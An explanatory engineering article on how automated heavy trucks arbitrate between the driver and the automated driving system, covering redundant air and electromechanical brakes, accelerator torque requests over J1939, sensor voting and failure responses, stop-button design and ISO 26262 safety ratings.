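| Waymo (12,623,645) | Inside the braking assemblies | Yes, though a failed controller's backup valves may have to open first | After the pressures meet |
| Volvo (11,691,609) | In software; the two air circuits meet at each brake chamber | No such path described | One valve in each circuit, or one shared valve at each wheel |

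### Keeping a backup circuit ready

A backup circuit that starts with an empty line needs time to fill it. Volvo's answer is to keep the backup line charged to between 85% and 95% of the pressure in the main one. With 4 bar in the main circuit:

0.85 × 4 bar = 3.4 bar

0.95 × 4 bar = 3.8 bar

The backup pressure therefore stays at 3.4 to 3.8 bar. The select-high valve keeps it out of the brake chamber because the main pressure, 4 bar, is higher. If the main pressure collapses, the shuttle moves across as soon as that pressure falls below the backup's, and the chamber keeps at least 3.4 bar. The second controller then has to add only 0.2 to 0.6 bar to restore the original braking.

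The patent requires this changeover to take less than one second and reports times as short as 0.3 or even 0.2 seconds, but it doesn't describe the tests. At 90 km/h (25 m/s), a truck travels 7.5 metres in 0.3 seconds and 25 metres in one second.

The truck is still braking over that distance, so the loss is much smaller than those figures suggest. The next table assumes that 4 bar slows the truck by 4 m/s² and that braking is proportional to pressure.

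| Pressure during the changeover | Duration | Stopping distance from 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bar (no failure) | – | 78 m |
| 3.4 bar | 0.3 s | 79 m |
| 3.4 bar | 1 s | 82 m |
| 0 bar | 0.3 s | 86 m |
| 0 bar | 1 s | 103 m |

On these assumptions, a slow changeover with a charged backup is better than a fast one with an empty line.

When the automation eases off from 4 bar to 1 bar, the pressure in the charged backup has to fall as well. If it stays at 3.4 bar, the select-high valve passes that pressure on and the truck keeps braking.

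Volvo's second controller takes over when the first reports a critical fault, stops communicating, or sends a counter that has stopped advancing. The first cannot regain control until the truck has stopped and repeated its start-up checks. According to the patent, a fast changeover may be unnecessary below 40 km/h or when the truck is hardly braking.

A cheaper variant uses the parking brake circuit as the backup. Air pressure holds the spring brakes off, so the controller brakes by lowering the pressure rather than raising it. It first lowers the pressure from its normal 8 or 9 bar to 5 or 6, so that a small further drop applies the brakes quickly.

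Waymo's method for detecting a failure relies partly on the truck's speed. The computer sends a braking command to the first controller, and if the speed has not changed after a set time, it sends the command to another. If that fails too, it can try the third, or apply the parking brake by cutting the power to a pair of valves. If each wait lasted half a second, a truck at 25 m/s would travel 25 metres before the computer tried the third controller.

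The computer does not have to wait if a controller reports its own failure, and it can also command the second and third together. An unchanged speed does not always mean the brakes have failed, since a truck on a steep descent may hold a constant speed because its brakes are working.

Adding more controllers through select-high valves reduces one danger and increases another. The truck loses its brakes only if every source of pressure fails, but it brakes unnecessarily if any one of them sticks on. Suppose each source has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to brake and the same chance of sticking on, and that the faults are independent:

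| Sources of pressure | Chance of no braking | Chance of unwanted braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 333 |

That is usually a good trade-off, because a heavy truck that cannot stop is more dangerous than one that stops without reason. But the more redundant the brakes are, the more the truck needs a reliable way to release them.

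### A switch in place of a select-high valve

In *Highly Redundant Safety Scheme and Its Experimental Validation*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a valve that switches between the pedal circuit and the electronic circuit without comparing their pressures. The valve connects the brakes to the pedal circuit when it has no power and to the electronic circuit when it does. In the electronic circuit, an intake valve and an exhaust valve regulate the pressure.

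A switching valve has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to a select-high valve. If the automation is braking at 2 bar and the driver presses at 3.5 bar, her extra pressure has no effect until the controller switches circuits or copies her request. But if the electronic side sticks at 6 bar, cutting power to the switching valve gives her the full range of the pedal, including releasing the brakes.

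The design includes backup parts for the most likely failures. Each of the three valves has two electromagnetic coils, and two sensors measure the outlet pressure. The controller monitors the current in the coils to detect a broken coil or a stuck valve. When a part fails, the controller uses the backup if it can and otherwise switches to manual braking.

On a test bench, the researchers set a target of 0.7 megapascals, or 7 bar, and introduced faults one at a time.

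The tests covered three faults in the main pressure sensor: a signal of zero, a signal 1 bar too high, and a signal multiplied by 1.2. In each case the system detected the fault and switched to the other sensor, and the outlet pressure stayed at 7 bar. Without the switch, a controller using the faulty sensor would have settled at 6 bar with the added error and at about 5.8 bar with the multiplied one. With a zero signal, it would have kept raising the pressure.

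They then disconnected one coil at a time in the intake and exhaust valves. The valves moved later and the pressure fluctuated, but the system could still regulate it, even when the target rose and fell between 0 and 7 bar every two seconds.

Researchers simulated a stuck valve by feeding the fault detector the coil current of a valve that had stuck. The system changed to manual mode, and when the driver pressed the pedal, air from the manual tank filled the brake chamber.

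The sensor and coil tests are good evidence that the spare parts work as intended, at least on a bench with one fault at a time. The stuck-valve test is weaker evidence because the valve was free to move. It showed that the software detects the fault and changes mode, but not that a jammed valve would let the driver's air through. Bao and colleagues assume that manual braking remains if the switching valve cannot switch. That holds if the valve jams in its resting position, but jamming in the powered position would presumably cut off the pedal.

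### Knorr-Bremse's redundant brakes

Manual mode doesn't help when nobody is in the driver's seat, so brake makers are duplicating the electronic control. Knorr-Bremse calls its redundant system rGSBC, and IAA Transportation's *Knorr-Bremse Showcases Technologies for Zero-Emission and Highly Automated Commercial Vehicles* (August 2026) still gives 2027 as the start of series production.

The system adds a second, independent path to Knorr-Bremse's existing brake control. According to All About Industries, this path can slow the truck with full anti-lock control after a fault. Anti-lock control is its main advantage over a backup that uses unregulated air from the pedal, particularly for an articulated truck, which can jackknife if its wheels lock. The planned responses to a fault range from a minimal risk manoeuvre to completing the journey.

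Truck makers that choose the ordinary version can upgrade to the redundant one, according to MotorIndia's *Knorr-Bremse presents innovative, safety-critical solutions at IAA Transportation*. Automotive World reports that the Japanese order for 1,100 trucks and buses with redundant steering also includes rGSBC. Daimler Truck has taken a similar approach. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the company's Level 4 chassis, an early version of which went to Waymo, has two electronic units on top of the pneumatic system's own safeguards.

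Knorr-Bremse's system accepts commands from a "virtual driver" and from manual controls. The published descriptions do not explain what happens when both command braking, or whether air from the pedal can still reach the brakes if both electronic paths fail. A select-high rule, which applies the stronger of the two braking commands, would be the obvious choice. The company could implement it in a valve or in software, but only a valve would protect the driver from a fault common to both electronic paths.

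### What replaces pedal air in electromechanical brakes

An electromechanical brake uses an electric motor at the wheel, instead of compressed air, to press the pads against the disc. MotorIndia describes a Knorr-Bremse system of this kind with a redundant power supply, a redundant control unit and a built-in parking brake.

In such a truck, the driver's foot produces only electrical signals. Two power supplies take the place of the two air tanks, and duplicated controllers take the place of the two pneumatic circuits. The select-high rule becomes a comparison between two numbers:

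brake force = max(automated request, driver's request)

The pedal can still add braking under this rule, but only while at least one controller and one power supply are working. The steering wheel in a steer-by-wire system has the same dependence.

A stuck brake also has to be released differently because there is no air to vent. If a motor loses power while pressing the pads, a mechanism can either hold them in place, which keeps the braking but may leave the wheel dragging, or let them spring back, which frees the wheel but loses its share of the braking. Designers face the same choice with Tiwari and Brown's valve, but with motors they can choose separately for each wheel, and the other wheels can partly compensate.

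Engineers who spoke to Heavy Duty Trucking in 2021 saw clear advantages in electric brakes. Mark Gregory of Haldex said they tend to have about half as many parts as air brakes and allow more precise control at each wheel. The main obstacle was the millions of air-braked trailers that will stay on the road for decades. Wolfgang Hahn of ZF expected electronic brakes to appear on tractors first and on trailers later, once the industry had developed redundant air and data lines between the two.

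A tractor with electric brakes would therefore still need compressed air to work the brakes of an older trailer. If its designers also kept a foot valve for those brakes, the driver could apply them without software, even though the tractor's own brakes depended on it.

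## What happens when the driver presses the accelerator?

Pressing the accelerator sends a torque request to the engine or motor controller, which compares it with any request from the ADS. If the controller applies the higher request, the driver can always add power but cannot remove the power requested by the ADS by lifting her foot. Such a truck therefore needs another way to cut drive torque when the ADS requests too much.

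### The pedal's two position signals

A truck's accelerator pedal turns through a small angle, and a sensor converts that angle into a voltage. The *Williams Customer Specification* (Williams Controls, 2009) gives the angle as 17 degrees for a pedal used with Cummins engines. It warns that the voltage can stick at any level within its normal range and that the pedal assembly cannot detect this fault. The engine controller cannot distinguish a stuck sensor from a driver holding the pedal still.

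The pedal therefore has two electrically independent outputs. Williams Controls recommends using the first for pedal position and the second only to check the first. Many carmakers prefer one signal to have twice the voltage of the other, according to *EDR accelerator pedal data can be wrong* (2023), because this makes faults easier to detect. In a healthy pedal:

signal A − 2 × signal B = 0

Suppose the driver holds the pedal where signal A is 2 volts and signal B is 1 volt. If A sticks at 2 volts and she eases off until B falls to 0.4 volts, A minus twice B is 1.2 volts instead of zero, which indicates a fault. A short circuit between the two signal wires would also show up, because both would then carry the same voltage.

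This check cannot detect a stuck signal until the pedal moves. It also cannot detect a pedal trapped under a floor mat, because both signals correctly indicate that the pedal is down.

*Williams Customer Specification* (Williams Controls, 2007) describes an older design with one position signal and an idle validation switch, which shows only whether the pedal is at rest. If the position signal stuck at 40%, the switch would reveal the fault when the driver lifted her foot completely, but not if she eased off to 20%.

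Engines from different makers respond differently to a fault in the accelerator pedal signal. Detroit Diesel's *SPN 2623* (2016), a service document, shows a pedal with a separate power supply and ground wire for each signal. The controller compares the signals continuously and typically takes two seconds to register an excessive difference. The document lists no engine reaction and no dashboard lamp for that fault, so the driver might not know about it. Volvo's *Engine control interface, Speed control* describes an engine that drops to idle if the pedal message is missing or faulty.

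### From pedal position to torque

The controller uses stored tables to convert pedal position into a torque request, usually expressed as a percentage of a fixed reference torque. SAE International's *Vehicle Application Layer* (2016), part of the J1939 standard for heavy-vehicle data networks, defines this as the torque developed in the cylinders, including what the engine needs to overcome its own friction. If the reference is 2,500 N·m, a 50% request means 1,250 N·m in the cylinders. With 200 N·m of friction and other losses, 1,050 N·m would reach the gearbox.

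In the Volvo engine, the pedal position instead sets the requested engine speed, from idle at 0% to maximum speed at 100%. Holding the pedal halfway down should keep the engine near one speed, so its torque rises when the load increases.

### How the ADS requests torque

An ADS can send its request over the J1939 network in a message called Torque/Speed Control 1 (TSC1). J1939 messages can carry a destination address, as Kvaser's *J1939 Overview* explains, so a torque request can go to the engine and not to the brake controller. TSC1 has four control modes:

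- **Override disabled:** the sender withdraws its earlier request.
- **Speed control:** the engine holds the requested speed.
- **Torque control:** the engine produces the requested torque.
- **Speed/torque limit:** the engine stays below the requested limit and otherwise responds to the pedal as usual.

The sender also gives its request one of four priorities. The highest is for urgent safety functions such as braking, and the lowest is for conveniences such as cruise control. These priorities rank TSC1 requests against each other. The engine's software determines how the driver's pedal ranks against them.

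Every J1939 message also has a separate priority from 0 to 7, which determines which message goes first when two controllers start transmitting at the same time. Training slides from Enovation Controls assign high priority to torque control, but this priority does not affect whether the engine follows the ADS or the driver.

An exchange might run as follows:

1. The ADS sends the engine a TSC1 message in torque control mode, requesting 20%. The scale starts at −125% and rises in steps of 1%, so 20% travels as the number 145.
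2. The engine controller checks the number. Values up to 250 are valid, while 254 signals an error and 255 means that there is no request.
3. Nobody is pressing the pedal, so the engine produces 20%. The controller reports the driver's demand (0%) and the actual torque (20%) separately.
4. The ADS repeats the request, typically every 10 milliseconds, even if it has not changed.
5. The driver presses the pedal far enough to request 50%. The reported driver's demand rises to 50%, and arbitration determines the torque.
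6. The ADS detects the driver's demand and either keeps requesting 20% or withdraws by sending "override disabled".

If the messages stop without withdrawing the last request, the engine controller has to drop it after a timeout. With a 50-millisecond timeout, for example, a truck at 80 km/h would travel about a metre before the controller went back to responding only to the pedal.

*Longitudinal Deep Truck* (2021) reports that the signals available to an ADS developer vary between truck models. It describes a J1939 interface that the team built themselves to reach the engine's torque controls.

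### Three arbitration rules

UN Regulation 157 lets the manufacturer choose whether the accelerator overrides the ADS. If the accelerator does override it, the software could apply the higher of the driver's and the ADS's throttle requests, give the driver priority while she is pressing the pedal, or deactivate the ADS when she presses the pedal.

| ADS request | Driver's request | Maximum request | Driver priority | Deactivation |
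|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% (stuck) | Presses to 20%, then lifts her foot | 80% throughout | 20%, then 80% | 20%, then 0% |

Maximum arbitration applies the select-high rule to torque. The truck follows the larger of the driver's and the ADS's requests, so the pedal has the same dead zone, with no effect until the driver requests more torque than the ADS. Drivers know this from cruise control, where pressing the accelerator can only add power.

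Driver priority removes the dead zone, but pressing the accelerator lightly on a climb could cut the torque from 50% to 20% and slow the truck unexpectedly. Driver priority also returns control to a faulty ADS as soon as the driver lifts her foot.

Of these rules, only deactivation removes the stuck request, provided the engine controller actually stops following it. Under Regulation 157, however, the driver must also be holding the wheel for the system to deactivate.

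A stuck request for drive torque is usually more dangerous than a stuck brake, because it keeps pushing the truck forward.

### When the automation is stuck at 80%

At motorway speed, the brakes can usually overcome the engine. Suppose full torque would give a 40-tonne truck 350 kilowatts at 80 km/h. Ignoring losses, a request stuck at 80% then produces:

0.8 × 350,000 W ÷ 22.2 m/s ÷ 40,000 kg ≈ 0.3 m/s²

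If a request for engine torque sticks while the driver brakes at 4 m/s² and the truck stays in the same gear, the engine lengthens the stop from 62 to 67 metres. If the driver brakes gently, at 1 m/s², it lengthens the stop from about 247 to 353 metres and adds heat to the brakes. In a low gear, as in a freight yard, the same engine torque produces much more force at the wheels, so a stuck request is harder to brake against.

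**Cutting torque when the driver brakes.** Brake-throttle override reduces drive torque when the driver presses the brake, even if the accelerator is also down. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed requiring it in 2012, but only for vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The agency dropped the proposal in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2019), partly because every new light vehicle sold in the US already had such a system by model year 2018. That doesn't show that heavy trucks have one. On an automated truck, the override also has to cancel the ADS's torque request, since cancelling only the pedal's request would leave the ADS's 80% request in place.

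A timeout detects when a sender has stopped transmitting, and a counter that must advance with each message detects when a sender is repeating an old command. Neither check helps if the automated driving system (ADS) mistakenly keeps calculating new commands of 80%.

The supplier Delphi told NHTSA that an engine should be able to keep about 50% of its maximum torque after an electronic throttle disconnection, because a complete loss of power could startle the driver. In the example above, a 50% limit would reduce the unwanted push from 0.3 to 0.2 m/s². The truck could still clear a junction, but it could also still hit something.

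Some commenters on NHTSA's proposal called the clutch, which disconnects the engine from the wheels, a viable failsafe in vehicles with manual gearboxes. A truck with an automated gearbox usually has no clutch pedal, so the driver has to select neutral and rely on the gearbox controller to carry out the shift. Neutral also removes engine braking, which a loaded truck may need on a descent.

**Shutting down the engine or motor separately.** In some electric drives, the main vehicle controller can bypass a faulty motor controller and directly disable the circuit that switches the motor's current. A diesel could have an independent fuel cut-off, but using it would also stop an engine-driven steering pump and air compressor, so the steering could become heavy just as the driver takes over.

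| Remedy | ADS falls silent | ADS keeps sending a wrong request | Engine or motor controller is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake-throttle override | Works | Works | May fail if the faulty controller has to make the cut |
| Rejecting stale commands | Works | No effect | No effect |
| Torque limit | Reduces the push | Reduces the push | May fail if the faulty controller applies the limit |
| Opening the driveline | Works | Works | Works if the gearbox responds |
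| Separate shutdown | Works | Works | Works |

The separate shutdown covers the most faults but is the most disruptive, so it makes sense to try the brake-throttle override first and use the shutdown only if torque does not fall.

### The US return-to-idle rule

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 124 requires the throttle to return to idle when the driver releases the accelerator, or when part of the accelerator control system breaks or disconnects. FindLaw's *Standard No. 124; Accelerator control systems* lists a limit of two seconds for vehicles above 4,536 kilograms and one second for lighter ones. The limit is three seconds for any vehicle tested between −18 and −40 °C. A truck at 80 km/h travels 44 metres in two seconds.

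The standard dates from the time of mechanical linkages. According to the Federal Register (2002), two springs pulled the throttle closed. If the pedal linkage came apart, a spring attached directly to the carburettor or diesel fuel rack still returned the throttle to idle. If one spring came off, the other let the driver keep control.

Bendix argued in 1992 that an electronic pedal assembly fell outside the standard. NHTSA's chief counsel rejected this, writing that the danger of a runaway vehicle was the same whether the controls were electronic or mechanical (Rice, 1992). Even an electronically controlled diesel has a "throttle" in the legal sense, because some component regulates engine speed in response to the driver.

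The failsafe requirement therefore covers electronic throttles, but only for disconnection and severance. It applies to a broken pedal wire but not to a software error or a signal stuck at a plausible voltage. NHTSA twice proposed better tests for electronic systems, then withdrew them. In 2019 it doubted that disconnection was the main risk in such systems, and noted that normal idle output could vary by more than the 50% tolerance it had proposed.

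The standard also gives little protection against a faulty ADS. It defines the accelerator control system by its response to the driver's pedal, and cruise control already keeps the engine driving the vehicle when nobody is pressing that pedal. On a plain reading, an ADS that requests 80% after the driver releases the pedal does not breach the return-to-idle rule.

### What a press on the accelerator may mean

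A driver who presses the accelerator may want to overtake, may be resting her foot on the pedal, or may have mistaken it for the brake. The two position signals can agree in all three cases, because they show only how far the pedal is pressed.

A threshold can screen out a resting foot, much as a torque threshold screens out a resting hand, but it can't screen out pressing the wrong pedal, because a driver who believes she is braking is likely to press hard and keep pressing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that pedal misapplication was a factor in five heavy-vehicle accidents it investigated between 2005 and 2008. In all five, the drivers either reported a loss of braking or were seen trying unsuccessfully to stop (NTSB, 2009), so pressing the wrong pedal can evidently feel like brake failure.

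Under both maximum arbitration and driver priority, the truck would accelerate if the driver pressed the accelerator by mistake. Ignoring the pedal would prevent that, but would also stop a driver from accelerating off a level crossing. A better rule would take the surroundings into account. A firm press with the indicator on and an empty lane alongside probably means the driver is overtaking, while the same press towards stationary traffic probably does not. This rule depends on the ADS seeing the traffic correctly, so it is least reliable when the driver is intervening because the ADS has missed something.

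The Board recommended interlocks that require the driver to press the brake before shifting into gear. NHTSA (2016) replied that it was pursuing alternatives. An interlock could prevent some mistakes when the driver sets off, but none once the truck is moving.

### Retarders and regenerative braking

A retarder slows a truck through the engine or driveline without using the wheel brakes. *Redundant motion control for a vehicle with a redundant braking arrangement* notes that a retarder works best above a certain speed and often cannot stop a truck within a reasonable distance. Electric trucks can get a similar effect from regenerative braking, in which the drive motor charges the battery.

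These systems make maximum arbitration riskier, because braking torque is negative. Suppose an electric truck is descending a hill with the ADS requesting −30%, and the driver's foot rests on the accelerator at 5%:

max(−30%, 5%) = 5%

The light touch on the accelerator cancels all the regenerative braking. On a 5% downhill slope, ignoring drag and the small push from the motor, the truck would gain almost 18 km/h in ten seconds. A safer rule would handle braking requests separately and let the accelerator cancel them only if the driver pressed it deliberately and there was enough room ahead.

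In a diesel truck with a retarder on the driveline, the engine and retarder could work against each other and turn fuel into heat. An electric motor cannot drive and brake at once, so its controller must set a single torque.

A driver may press both pedals on purpose, for example to hold a loaded truck on the brake while building torque for a hill start. Brake-throttle override can allow for this based on the truck's speed, which pedal the driver pressed first and how long both have been down. When the override does cut drive torque, an electric truck can continue regenerative braking.

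Some cars restore drive torque only once the driver has released the brake and pressed the accelerator further. An automated truck needs a similar rule for its automated driving system (ADS). If an 80% request from the ADS were still pending when the driver released the brake, the truck would surge forward, so the controller should require a new request after fresh checks.

Regenerative braking also depends on the battery having room for the energy. When the battery is full, the air brakes must supply the missing force, whether the request came from the driver or the ADS.

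## What if the sensors that detect the driver fail or disagree?

If one sensor fails, the truck can detect the driver through another, as long as the two do not depend on the same power supply, controller or network. If the sensors disagree, the truck needs a rule for deciding whether the driver has intervened. Accepting any one signal makes the truck less likely to miss a real override but more likely to hand over control by accident, while requiring two signals to agree has the opposite effect.

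### What each signal depends on

The table traces the signals through a plausible truck with one battery and one data network. Wiring varies between models, and truck makers rarely publish it.

| Signal | Controller that reads it | Power supply | Fault that also removes other signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering torque and angle | Steering | Steering circuit | Steering controller failure removes both |
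| Brake pedal position | Brakes | Brake circuit | Brake controller failure also removes line pressure |
| Brake-line pressure | Brakes | Brake circuit | Brake controller failure also removes pedal position |
| Accelerator position | Engine or motor | Engine circuit | None before the shared network |
| Hand contact | Cab | Cab circuit, through the rotating cable behind the steering wheel | A broken cable also removes the disengage button |
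| Disengage button on the wheel | Cab | Cab circuit, through the same cable | A broken cable also removes hand contact |
| Seat occupancy | Cab | Cab circuit | Cab controller failure also removes hand contact and the button |

All these signals travel to the ADS over the same network. A flat battery, a network failure or a software error in the ADS can therefore prevent it from detecting the driver's input, no matter how many sensors the truck has.

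A gateway that carried all the driver's signals would also be a single point of failure. Truck & Off-Highway Engineering's *Accelerating Truck Autonomy* (2021) describes a gateway controller that the self-driving truck company Embark used to connect its ADS to different makers' drive-by-wire systems. Embark wanted no single point of failure.

Designers can avoid part of this problem by having the steering or brake controller handle the override directly. If the steering controller measures the driver's push and drops the ADS command, the measurement doesn't have to cross the network.

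A seat occupancy sensor shows only whether somebody is there to intervene, not whether they are intervening. An empty-seat reading should not block an override, because a driver who stamps on the brake may lift herself off the seat.

### One signal, two signals or a vote

Suppose each sensor misses a real input with a probability of 0.001. If the truck has two independent sensors and accepts a signal from either, it misses the input only when both fail:

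0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

If both sensors must agree, one failure is enough to miss the input:

1 − 0.999² ≈ 0.002

With two-out-of-three voting, the truck misses the input when at least two of its three sensors do:

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

These figures assume that the sensors fail independently. If 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a loss of power, the result for two sensors changes to:

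0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005

That is about fifty times worse. In a fleet whose drivers override the ADS a total of 1,000 times a day, a truck would miss an input about once every 20 days instead of once every 1,000 days.

The same arithmetic applies to the opposite error, in which a sensor registers an input that the driver did not make. Suppose each sensor has a 0.001 chance of doing this when the truck hits a pothole.

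| Rule | Missed input, independent sensors | Missed input, 5% shared causes | False takeover, independent sensors | False takeover, 5% shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 500 | about 1 in 500 |
| Both of two | 1 in 500 | about 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| Two of three | 1 in 333,000 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 333,000 | 1 in 19,000 |

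Only voting among the sensors keeps both missed inputs and false detections rare. Adding more sensors hardly helps once most failures come from causes the sensors share. Even if a signal from any one of three sensors were enough, the truck would still miss about 1 driver input in 20,000. Halving the failures from shared causes would nearly halve the misses.

The 5% is only an example, and the true share is hard to know. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) identified 1,005 possible causes of unsafe control in a generic system for light vehicles. Of these, 312 were external disturbances and 289 were harmful interactions with other parts of the vehicle. Both groups include things that could affect several sensors at once, such as moisture or electrical interference. The true share can't be calculated from these counts because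 they don't measure how often each cause occurs. Engineers use common mode analysis to look for single events that would make supposedly independent parts fail together.

Voting also requires sensors that measure the same action. If a driver brakes with her hands in her lap, the steering torque and hand contact sensors correctly register nothing. A majority vote among those two and the brake pedal sensor would reject her braking. It makes more sense to vote within each control, for example among pedal force, pedal travel and line pressure, and then respond if the vote for any one control shows driver input.

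Redundancy also depends on detecting the first failure. If one of two sensors has been dead for a month, the truck is back to missing 1 input in 1,000. A disengage button is especially prone to undetected failure because drivers may hardly ever press it. One remedy is a button with two contacts that always switch in opposite directions. If both are open or both are closed, the controller can detect the fault before anyone needs the button.

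### How the truck finds a bad signal

A plausibility check compares a signal with what is physically possible. If the brake pedal is halfway down but the foot valve's outlet pressure stays at zero, either a sensor or the air supply has failed. The check has to allow for the time air pressure takes to build up, or it would report a fault at every quick press.

According to Becker and colleagues, basic sensor diagnostics might find only values that are out of range or stuck. More thorough diagnostics also find a constant offset, and the most thorough find oscillation as well.

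An offset in the torque sensor can make the truck ignore a deliberate override or hand over control when the driver didn't intend it. Suppose the override threshold is 3 N·m and the sensor reads 2 N·m too far to the left. If the driver deliberately applies 4 N·m to the right, the sensor reads 2 N·m, which is too little to trigger a takeover. If a hand resting on the wheel applies 1.5 N·m to the left, the sensor reads 3.5 N·m, which triggers one.

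Sensor faults are easier to find when the sensors measure different quantities. Nebula's *Tesla patents redundant brake-by-wire system with safety checks* describes a patent granted on 1 December 2026 in which one controller reads how hard the driver presses the pedal and another reads how far it moves. Each controller rates the validity of its own braking command, and a separate monitor rates both. Processors in the brake units use the three ratings to choose a command. If a bottle jammed the pedal, a driver's press would produce high force and little travel. Two travel sensors would both measure little travel and miss the driver's attempt to brake hard. The patent does not show that any truck uses the design.

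If two brake sensors disagree and there is no third sensor or validity rating to settle it, the truck can provisionally accept the higher reading, since extra braking is usually safer than a missed emergency stop. Steering has no similarly safer default, because responding to a falsely detected push to the left can be as dangerous as missing a real push to the right.

The message that carries the reading can also be faulty. A checksum helps catch corrupted messages. The sender calculates a number from the message's contents, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If electrical interference has changed a pedal position of "50%" to "0%", the two results normally differ. The message counters and timeouts that protect the ADS's torque requests can protect the driver's signals too. The counter stops advancing if a frozen gateway keeps repeating "0%", and the timeout expires if the brake controller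 stops sending messages.

After a timeout, the ADS should treat the driver's input as unknown. If the software replaced the missing reading with zero, it would register no braking even if the driver was pressing the brake pedal.

A watchdog checks the controller itself. It is a timer, preferably on a separate circuit, that the controller's software must reset at regular intervals. If the software freezes, the timer runs out and the watchdog restarts the controller or disconnects its output. While the controller restarts, the truck cannot use it to detect the driver. A simple watchdog cannot detect a wrong override threshold if the software still resets the timer on time. More thorough watchdogs give the controller a small calculation and check the answer.

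Becker and colleagues put the time available to detect and contain many serious faults at well under a second. But a controller usually has to check several readings in a row before it reports a fault, because reporting one after a single odd reading would raise many false alarms.

### What to do after a sensor fails

Becker and colleagues give example responses for a system with at least triple redundancy. After one failure, the system warns the driver and switches off after a set time. After two, it slows the vehicle and steers it to the side of the road. If every redundant part has failed, it stops the vehicle in its lane with the hazard lights on.

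The same steps would suit driver-input sensors. A truck that has lost one of three torque sensors can still detect a push, but if the remaining two disagree, it cannot tell which is wrong. It should ask the driver to take over while detection still works. With all three lost, it can still steer itself, but a driver who has spotted a danger may have to steer against the force of the motor.

### Stop buttons

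A disengage button can either send the ADS a software command to stop or open the electrical circuit that carries ADS commands to the actuators. Opening the circuit does not depend on the ADS, which may be the part that has failed.

| Situation | Button that sends a message | Button that cuts the command |
|---|---|---|
| ADS software has frozen | May do nothing | Stops the command |
| Network has failed | Does nothing if its message uses that network | Stops the command |
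| Wire to the button breaks | Button may stop working unnoticed | Has the same effect as a press |
| Driver presses it in a bend | ADS can keep steering during the handover | Steering motor stops at once |

For a machine bolted to a factory floor, removing power is usually the safe choice. A truck at 80 km/h keeps moving, and somebody or something has to steer it. Suppose the motor is holding the truck in a bend with a radius of 500 metres when the driver hits the button with her hands off the wheel. If the front wheels straighten, the truck moves outwards relative to its lane at:

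(22.2 m/s)² ÷ 500 m ≈ 1 m/s²

With just under half a metre to spare on each side of its lane, it would reach the line in about one second.

If the button cuts only the ADS command, the power steering, anti-lock control and pedal sensors can keep working, but cutting the truck's whole electrical supply would disable some of the equipment the driver needs to take over.

Braking automatically when someone presses the button is not always safe either. Pezzano, Dhurjati and colleagues (2022), in *Final version Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept*, studied electronically linked convoys of heavy trucks for a European research project. In one case, a truck at 90 km/h brakes unexpectedly at 3.5 m/s² with another vehicle at least one second behind. If the driver behind does nothing, the vehicles collide after 3.7 seconds at a speed difference of 45.9 km/h. If that driver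 takes 1.55 seconds to react, they must brake at more than 4.2 m/s² to avoid the collision.

A cut-off for a moving truck would therefore work better in stages:

1. Cut the ADS's request for drive torque immediately, through a circuit that does not depend on the ADS.
2. Keep steering until the driver is holding the wheel, with a backup controller if the main one is faulty.
3. If nobody takes over, brake gently enough for the traffic behind to react.
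4. Cut the remaining actuator commands once the truck has stopped.

Keeping the steering active would be wrong if the steering motor were pulling the truck towards a barrier. A test driver whose hands are already on the wheel is better off with an immediate electrical cut. Becker and colleagues likewise list immediate disengagement as a safe state only for Level 1 and for Level 2 systems that keep the driver engaged.

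### How serious is each error under ISO 26262?

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. It assigns each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which determines how rigorously engineers must design and test the parts involved. An ASIL is not a failure rate. It depends on three ratings:

- **Severity**, from S1 for light or moderate injuries to S3 for injuries that are likely to kill or may do so.
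- **Exposure**, from E1 for very rare driving situations to E4 for common ones, such as those that take up more than 10% of driving time.
- **Controllability**, from C1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid harm to C3 if fewer than 90% could.

The standard combines them in a table, which gives the same results as adding the three numbers. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For anything lower, ordinary quality management is enough.

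A false detection could switch off a Level 3 system on a motorway while the driver is reading. A crash could kill (S3), motorway driving is common (E4) and few distracted drivers could recover in time (C3). These ratings add up to 10, which makes the hazard ASIL D. If the driver is watching the road with her hands on the wheel and almost anyone could correct the error, controllability is C1 and the hazard is ASIL B.

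Becker and colleagues reached the same ratings for a lane-centring system. They counted a failure to disengage on request as one form of "improper transition of control":

| Error | Closest hazard in the analysis | Attentive driver, Levels 1 and 2 | Inattentive driver at Level 2, or any driver at Level 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver input not detected | Improper transition of control | B | D | D, if a person can take over |
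| Driver input falsely detected | Unexpected loss of lane centring | B | D | D |

The analysis covers vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, so a heavy truck needs a separate one. A truck with a steering shaft might justify a better controllability rating than a steer-by-wire truck, because only a shaft lets the driver overpower the steering motor when the sensors miss her input.

In their study of heavy trucks, Pezzano and colleagues rated an unexpected disengagement from the convoy ASIL B. This is lower than the D for a false takeover because a truck that leaves the convoy can still drive itself using its own sensors. When a single failure, such as a loss of power, removed control of steering, braking and acceleration together, they rated it D.

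In the unexpected-braking example, the method rates the hazard ASIL B when the vehicle behind is at least one second away. Oddly, it rates the hazard only ASIL A when the gap is shorter, because close following is less common, even though each such case is more dangerous.

At Level 3, failing to detect the driver's input and detecting input she didn't give both require ASIL D. A designer therefore can't move the override threshold to reduce one failure at the expense of the other, which is a strong argument for voting among sensors or for sensors that can detect their own faults. The standard also lets engineers meet a demanding requirement with several parts of lower ASILs, but only if they can show that the parts are independent, which may not be possible if the parts share a power cable.

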